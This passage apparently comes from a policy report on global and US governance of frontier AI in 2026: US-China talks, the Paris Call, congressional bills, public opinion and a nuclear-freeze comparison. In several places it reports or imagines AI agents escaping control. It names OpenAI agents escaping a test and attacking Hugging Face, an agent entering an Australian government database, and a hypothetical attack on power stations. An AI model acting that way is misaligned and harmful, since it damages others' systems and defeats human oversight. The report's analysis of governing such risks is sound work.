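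The experts and company heads who addressed the Council went further than the United States or China. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). That condition would limit AI development if governments enforced it, but neither Washington nor Beijing offered to do so. Bengio asked for something more modest, a common definition of AI incidents, and the issue became important within days.

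### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump received Xi at the White House on September 24. The next night, the White House announced a channel for incidents and the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that "incident" was not defined and that it wasn't clear what each side would have to tell the other.

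The channel could still prevent a disaster. Suppose an American company loses control of a group of AI agents and they start attacking Chinese power stations. Chinese officials might have only hours to decide whether this is an act of war. If American officials call to explain what happened and send technical details that help block the agents, China has less reason to retaliate. But this only works if the American officials know about the escape and are willing to admit it, and the Chinese officials believe them. Without an agreed definition of an incident, officials on either side could also decide that an embarrassing one didn't count.

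None of this conflicts with Trump's speech, because two governments can warn each other about accidents without giving a third body authority over them. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, Hürriyet Daily News reported, but his statement did not commit China to building it more slowly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent described the most specific result, which was that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This principle extends the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other operations. China had already taken this position publicly in September, when Fu told the Council that people should always keep the final decision, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026).

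The condition also looks easy to meet, because a commander could approve a bombing campaign, let software choose every target, and claim to have complied. The treaty that Guterres wanted by 2026 would ban weapons that work this way. The meeting produced nothing as specific on frontier models.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, between the two Trump-Xi meetings, Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, researchers and company heads by video. Six governments signed the resulting Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also took part, as did Bessent, but the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) did not list those three countries or the United States among the signatories.

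The signatories promised to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, according to Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would hold the non-sensitive results. Developers also promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut down their models, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported. These commitments are at levels two and three.

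OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the seven companies that signed, so important American developers accepted more than their own government did. The commitment may be weak, though, because the French announcement included neither a timetable nor penalties, and a company can install an off switch, even an unreliable one, and go on training more capable models. The French Center for AI Safety, which had campaigned for enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, said the call lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

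Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. That may make it easier for more states to join, but a common framework is less useful if each country applies it differently. Three days later, Britain and Norway issued a joint statement. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers AI security, international governance, computing power and defence.

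The table lists the main agreements and calls, using the five levels of commitment: dialogue (1), sharing information on incidents (2), common testing standards (3), banned uses (4) and limits on development (5).

| Text | Who joined | Notable absences | Main content | Binding? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Russia | Study shared risks, develop policies | No | 1 |
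| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | China | Connect safety institutes | No | 2 |
| Council of Europe convention, Sept 2024 | US, UK, EU and others signed | China | Protect human rights, consider bans on some uses | Yes, for states that ratify | Short of 4 |
| Biden-Xi understanding, Nov 2024 | US and China | – | Human control over nuclear weapons | No | 4 |
| Paris summit statement, Feb 2025 | 61 signatories, including China | US, UK | Open, ethical and safe AI | No | 1 |
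| UN resolution, Aug 2025 | All UN members, by consensus | – | Scientific panel, Global Dialogue | No duties on AI developers | 1 |
| New Delhi declaration, Feb 2026 | Over 80 countries, including the US and China | – | Voluntary cooperation | No | 1 |
| G7 statement, June 2026 | Seven rich democracies | China | Coordinate, assess economic effects | No | 1 |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity, June 2026 | US and partners | China | Promote AI rather than restrict it | No | None |
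| Call for Control, Sept 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | Tests, incident reports, a possible institution | No | 2–3 |
| Trump-Xi agreement, Sept 2026 | US and China | – | Dialogue, incident channel | No | 1–2 |
| Paris Call, Nov 2026 | Six countries and several companies | US, China, UK, Japan | Common evaluations, shutdown mechanisms | No | 2–3 |
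| Shenzhen understanding, Nov 2026 | US and China | – | Human involvement in major military operations | No | 4 |

### Who asks for the most

The 20 countries behind the September call ask for more than other governments do, but they would give up the least because none of them is home to a company at the very front of AI development. Mandatory tests would mostly apply to other countries' companies. The 20 countries' demands can still be sincere, since a country that can't stop a danger at its source has good reason to want inspectors there. Australia signed two days before its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database.

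France and Britain are in between. France has Mistral, which signed the Paris Call, and Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters and a respected testing institute. Both stayed off the Nordic list while promoting initiatives they could lead themselves. National prestige may explain this just as well as commercial interest.

Brazil has no frontier company, but it was not on the list of signatories either. Its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused technology firms of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries", Global Times reported. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in five of the seven countries they studied leaned towards international rules on AI, but only two of those five governments, Germany and South Africa, had joined the call when it was published. The United States and China, where people did not lean that way, also stayed out. Seven countries are too few to establish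 a pattern, but a public preference for international rules clearly doesn't ensure that a government will sign a given initiative.

More demanding texts have tended to attract fewer governments. The 28 Bletchley signatories promised mainly to study the problem. In September 2026, twenty countries asked for mandatory tests and a possible institution, and in November six committed to common evaluations. Even a vague text can fail to win US support, as the Paris statement did in 2025. The United States and China have not both joined any text that would require their companies to pass a test.

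### First steps or a substitute for limits?

In 2025, Guterres cited arms control and aviation safety as proof that countries can agree on rules for technologies that might destabilise their societies (UN News, 2025). Fortune reported that some experts want an AI deal that combines verification and mutual constraint, as arms control treaties do. The United States and the Soviet Union started with small steps. They set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty that August. In 1972 they agreed to cap some of their missiles.

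The pace is a problem, though, because nine years passed between the hotline and the missile caps. If AI diplomacy moved at the same pace from September 2026, the first cap would arrive in 2035, well after the end of the decade that Jacob Coxon warned about. Governments had already been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, so the hotline didn't produce the test ban. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced negotiations on limiting frontier AI development that could run alongside the new channel.

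Critics see the milder measures as a way to avoid limits. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said of the September call that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that the EU and the United States could already use laws against hacking and make developers liable for harm. Kratsios's speech at the Security Council gave the critics some evidence, because he listed American work with AI companies on testing and cybersecurity while rejecting a pause and global governance.

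Another concern comes from the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a channel that limits the damage from accidents makes racing more attractive because losing control does less harm. However, the same channel could also build the trust needed for a mutual pause. The added incentive to race could be large for a government that mainly fears hacked power stations. It is probably small for anyone who fears extinction, because the channel wouldn't help much against a superintelligence that had already escaped.

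So far, the American record fits the critics' view better. Trump's officials rejected global governance in September 2025 and in February, June and September 2026, and their wording changed little after the Hugging Face attack. The two agreements with Xi are new, but neither restricts what companies may build. The Nordic proposal looks more like a first step, since any future limit would need the standards, verification and capability thresholds that the proposed institution would provide.

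If the US-China dialogue is a first step toward limits on AI, we can expect officials to agree soon on what counts as an incident, and then on how to measure dangerous capabilities, since they can't cap a capability without measuring it. If the dialogue is a substitute for limits, we can expect them to keep meeting and exchanging best practices while the models improve.

Both countries also belong to the G20, whose leaders were due to meet in Miami in mid-December 2026 under American chairmanship. Britain takes over in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement, Stanciuc reported. He would need Trump's consent because the G20 works by consensus.

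## How far politicians respond to public support for limits

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed at least four measures that would let the government stop a dangerous AI model, and none had become law. Most rely on testing and emergency powers, which is roughly what voters choose when pollsters offer standards as an alternative to a ban. Only the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would make an international limit a goal of US policy.

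### What members of Congress have proposed

The Sanders-Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would commit the United States to seeking agreements that prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because this definition includes AI that only matches people, rather than far exceeding them, a strict regulator might apply the ban to some models that companies already sell.

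Common Dreams reported that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported the bill in the Data for Progress poll. But it was unclear how much support the bill would get in Congress, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the milder FRONTIER Act in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training above a hundredth of that amount. Under the act, developers would have to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviews. The commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are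 lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan published a revised outline in November, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Two stronger proposals followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a licensing regime, under which companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let a federal testing centre limit how fast capabilities grow, or the computing power and other inputs used to build new models. That would be a real limit on development, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would mean July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

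| Proposal | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 | Limit on development? | Seeks international agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Announced in September, not law | Yes, a ban and a pause | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat); Obernolte (Republican) on the original | Introduced in July, revised outline in November | Only in an emergency | Not among its main provisions |
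| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Introduced on December 3 | No, but release needs approval | Not among its main provisions |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft | Yes, if the regulator sets one | Not among its main provisions |

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act defend it mostly in domestic terms. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), in which Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, stressed clear rules, outside checks and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. A conservative can make that argument without endorsing a treaty.

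Politicians can also respond to a request for international action with a domestic bill. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the AI company employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", but the bill would mainly have an American agency track how well AI systems do AI research. Governments would also need such measurements for a treaty, so the bill is a useful step, but it would not require other countries to agree to anything.

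Politicians can react quickly to an incident with a bill that wouldn't have prevented it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. However, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and used a model the company hadn't released, so the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack.

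### Trump's accord with the companies

On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document about how companies should prevent AI from causing serious harm. Two weeks earlier, Trump had called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the accord describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

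The accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it names no common auditor and no testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House still followed up by creating a Super Intelligence Force, which gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

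This looks like a limited response to public worry. The accord offers something close to the independent safety standards that 86% of Americans wanted in Quinnipiac's September poll, but doesn't require companies to meet them. It doesn't slow development or involve another government either. Trump may also have been responding to the companies or to the Hugging Face attack, since all of these pressures came within a few months.

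### California, Britain and the European Union

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed mandatory safety tests in 2024, but in the autumn of 2026 he recommended emergency shutdown powers, continuous independent oversight and a cap on the computing power that a company may devote to AI systems doing AI research. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who supports the plan, argues that California could act before Congress because the governor and legislature broadly agree. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. But the measures were still recommendations in early December, and a court could object to a state regulating a national industry.

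In Britain, ControlAI has tried to persuade politicians one at a time. Leticia García, who briefed more than 70 members of Britain's legislatures for the group between late 2024 and May 2025, reported that very few were up to date on the risks of AI. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the UK Parliament had backed ControlAI's campaign for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. That is a considerable success for a small organisation, but the supporters make up less than a tenth of the two houses combined. They also endorsed national regulation rather than the treaty that ControlAI's poll had asked voters about.

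Labour's 2024 election manifesto had already promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but ministers then put off the bill for more than a year. A prime minister has more freedom in foreign policy, because British governments can negotiate treaties without asking Parliament first. If other leaders want an AI agreement, Andy Burnham's plan to broker one during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency could therefore matter more than another hundred signatures.

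Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, took up the warnings unusually early. In her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, she quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and proposed a global panel of experts like the one for climate change. Her later policies emphasised catching up in AI as much as controlling it. In 2025 the Commission launched a large investment programme and proposed delaying some of the EU's own AI rules. In September 2026 she again supported international control by signing the Finnish and Norwegian call, though more in the form of tests and verification than a cap.

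The EU already has a law that American campaigners would welcome, the AI Act. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it allows the Commission to order a model off the European market. The law binds 27 countries, so it is international in a sense, but it doesn't limit how capable companies can make their AI.

### What politicians know about public opinion

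Politicians can respond only to what they think the public wants, and they are often wrong about it. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 American state politicians and candidates for a 2018 study and found that those in both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were, probably because conservative voters contacted them more. A 2019 survey of senior congressional staff by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that staff also misjudged their constituents' views, and that those who relied more on business groups for information misjudged them more.

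Neither study covered AI, but the same could happen there, since industry supplied 37% of the witnesses at recent congressional hearings on AI. A congressional aide who mostly hears from companies may not realise how many voters want a slowdown. The distortion may have weakened since September 2026, when some companies began asking for a slowdown themselves.

Some officials do change their views. The survey of local US officials that found a partisan divide in 2022 and 2023 also found that Republicans' support for regulating AI had risen to a majority by 2023, after ChatGPT came out. This is what we would expect if public attention affects officials, though the survey had no control group and local officials have no say over treaties.

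Public opinion can influence politicians on foreign policy too. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia gave randomly chosen British MPs polling data about a military deployment in the South China Sea, and reported in 2022 that the data shifted the MPs' own preferences. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on an AI treaty, or to have published a survey asking members of Congress whether they would vote for one. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) recalled hearing about the existential threat from AI for years and doubted that everyone in Congress had.

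### Why wide support may achieve little

Politicians are unlikely to lose votes by ignoring an opinion that voters hold weakly. Only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues in early summer, but an NBC exit poll in November suggested it had become more important. In that poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The two figures aren't comparable, and the exit poll combined AI with data centres. Still, politicians may believe that voters now care more about AI, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, interpret the result as an apparent mandate to address it.

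So far Congress has moved faster on AI's local harms than on its catastrophic risks. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the cost of powering data centres. Voters approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, and elected William Lawrence of Michigan, who campaigned against a local data centre and wanted a pause in AI development. By contrast, Sam Liccardo said in mid-September that no serious AI bill had yet come to the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

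Organised opposition can stop a bill that has many supporters. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, requiring AI developers to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in a Republican primary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He may have won for other reasons, but promoting AI regulation evidently didn't prevent him from winning in a conservative state.

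The AI industry doesn't always win either. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite a technology trade group's request for a veto, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes. But opponents of a federal limit have an easier task than the companies had in those fights, because they need to block it only once, whether in a committee, in either house or at the president's desk.

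The new Congress will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so Democrats could need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Lau and colleagues mention a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' powers.

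An international limit is also harder to get because only the president can negotiate for the United States. Even if Congress passed the foreign policy clause in the Sanders-Casar bill over Trump's veto, it could not make him reach an agreement. A president who wants a treaty may still not get it through the Senate. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that left out commitments by developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year but never asked the Senate to approve it. An AI treaty without China would probably get a similar reception, because senators too can make their support depend on whether other countries take part.

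The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians try harder to avoid blame than to earn credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. If a president agreed to a pause and China then took the lead in AI, opponents could blame the agreement, but nobody could prove that the pause had prevented a disaster. Similarly, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on natural disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though preparation saved far more money.

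The attack on Hugging Face has also made inaction riskier for politicians. If a worse attack follows, voters could punish those who opposed controls after this one. Phil Aroneanu of the campaign group Irreplaceable expects the position of those who want no restrictions to "break dramatically", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Supporting a kill switch lets politicians show some action against rogue AI without slowing development beforehand, so they can avoid blame for either inaction or holding back AI.

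### What research on policymaking predicts

John Kingdon argued in 1984 that major policy changes happen when three things come together: people recognise a problem, someone has a workable solution ready, and the political mood or balance of power favours action. He called such a moment a policy window and warned that it soon closes, because attention may move on or politicians may feel they have already dealt with the problem.

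When ChatGPT came out in 2022, EU legislators were already working on the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed the year before with no specific rules for general-purpose models. They agreed on such rules by the end of 2023, despite resistance from France, Germany and Italy, whose governments had wanted companies to regulate themselves. In Washington, alarm peaked in September 2026, when the House had one week left before its election break and Speaker Mike Johnson was saying AI legislation couldn't be rushed.

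Kingdon's theory predicts that if Congress acts in 2027, it will adopt measures that are already written and backed by experienced sponsors, such as audits, incident reports and emergency shutdowns. The Sanders-Casar bill would set a goal of international agreement, and Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty, but no negotiations are under way that sudden alarm could bring to a conclusion. A weakness of the theory is that windows are much easier to identify after a law has passed than before.

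In a 1983 study of how often policy follows opinion, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro identified 357 substantial changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Policy moved in the same direction in 43% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22% and didn't move in 33%. When policy changed, it followed opinion about two-thirds of the time. It did so more often when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue mattered to people.

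The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast rose by about 14 points between 2023 and 2026, so Page and Shapiro's results suggest that policy is likely to become somewhat stricter. They give less reason to expect a pause, because support for one doesn't seem to have grown. Opinion and policy can also move together because politicians lead the public, or because an event like the Hugging Face attack changes both.

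Martin Gilens and Page reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2014. They compared public opinion on 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 with what the government did in the four years after each question was asked. Even when about 80% of Americans wanted a change, they got it only about 43% of the time. After accounting for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, Gilens and Page found that average citizens' preferences had almost no separate effect. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most issues, so average citizens often get what they want anyway.

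If AI were a typical issue, a proposal with 80% support would have slightly less than an even chance of becoming policy within four years. Mandatory safety standards are about that popular when the alternative is no regulation. Shared international standards, with 55% support, should do worse. The main reason to be more optimistic is that the AI industry is divided, and Gilens and Page's results suggest that the public is most likely to get the policies it wants when powerful groups want them too.

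### The nuclear freeze campaign

In early December 2026, AP reported that Irreplaceable was starting a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement began in 1980 with a short appeal by Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, for the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A New York Times and CBS News poll in May 1982 found that 72% of Americans favoured a freeze, but most opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union stronger. Support for limits on AI similarly falls when pollsters mention China.

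In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York. That November, nine states voted on advisory measures calling for a freeze, and all but Arizona approved them. About 60% of voters across the nine states were in favour, as were 52% in California, where opponents had campaigned hard. Support at the ballot box was lower than in the poll, but still a majority.

The House responded to public support for a nuclear freeze. In August 1982 it had rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202, preferring a weaker text that Ronald Reagan supported. Democrats gained 26 seats in November, and on May 4, 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Yet about three weeks later, the same House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile that a freeze would have stopped. By voting for both, many members could please supporters of the freeze without giving up the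 missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that October. Walter Mondale, who supported it, lost 49 states to Reagan in 1984.

Reagan opposed the freeze throughout. He suggested that foreign agents had helped to organise the movement, and argued in March 1983 that a freeze would reward the Soviet military build-up and remove Moscow's reason to negotiate. But he offered alternatives. In May 1982 he proposed deep cuts in long-range missiles, which let him claim he wanted more than a freeze. Talks with the Soviet Union began the next month. In 1983 he announced research into a defence against missiles.

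In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 while inspectors from the other side watched. The treaty went further than a freeze for these missiles, but it did not cover most of either country's nuclear arsenal, and both could keep developing other nuclear weapons.

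### Did the freeze movement matter?

Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. Lawrence Wittner argued in 2003 that protests in America and Europe pushed Reagan towards arms control and helped persuade Gorbachev that disarmament was possible. Jeffrey Knopf, in a 1998 study of several periods of protest, concluded that public pressure helped bring the Reagan administration into negotiations. Congress also became more willing to restrict new weapons. Reagan wanted to deploy 100 MX missiles, but in 1985 Congress capped them at 50.

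In 1997, Beth Fischer gave more weight to Reagan himself. In her account, his policy changed after frightening events in the autumn of 1983, including a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for war. Others credit Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and accepted larger cuts and more intrusive inspections than earlier Soviet leaders had. Reagan's supporters point out that the United States began deploying its own missiles in Europe in 1983, against the movement's wishes, and so had something to trade.

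It is unclear from the dates whether the movement produced the treaty. Reagan proposed eliminating these missiles in November 1981, after huge demonstrations in Western Europe but before the American campaign peaked. By 1987 the freeze movement was much weaker. There is fairly good evidence that the movement made Reagan negotiate sooner and made Congress less willing to pay for new missiles. The evidence that it produced the treaty is much weaker, because similar protests had achieved no such agreement before Gorbachev came to power.

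If AI follows the same course, campaigners can expect talks, softer language from the White House and some domestic restrictions. They can expect a binding agreement only if leaders in both countries come to want one. David Meyer, who studied the freeze movement in 1990, thought politicians had weakened it by adopting its language while making few changes. Supporters of a pause could make the same criticism of Trump's accord.

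### How AI differs from nuclear missiles

Inspectors could count the INF missiles and watch soldiers destroy them. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, so a treaty would more likely have to count the specialised chips used for training and check how they are being used. Even if a model were destroyed, people would still know how to train another.

A freeze also needed only two governments, because the United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons. The United States and China could agree on a first AI limit on their own, but Scher and colleagues expect other developers to catch up within a couple of years. Both superpowers already had enough warheads to destroy each other, so being slightly behind in 1983 mattered less than being behind in AI might.

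Governments ordered and paid for the missiles, so Congress could restrict the MX by refusing to fund it, and did. Private companies build frontier AI mainly with investors' money, so Congress has to pass a law to stop them, and the president can veto it. On the other hand, California can regulate the AI companies within its borders, while no American state could have frozen the nuclear arsenal. Several heads of AI companies have also asked the government to slow AI development, whereas missile manufacturers didn't ask it to slow the arms race.

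Because private companies develop AI, voters also have something to lose from limits on it. Few Americans in 1982 got anything from a new warhead except, perhaps, a sense of security or a job. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, and many of them own shares in the companies that make it, directly or through a pension. A politician who supports a freeze on frontier AI has to tell them that the next model will be delayed or never released.
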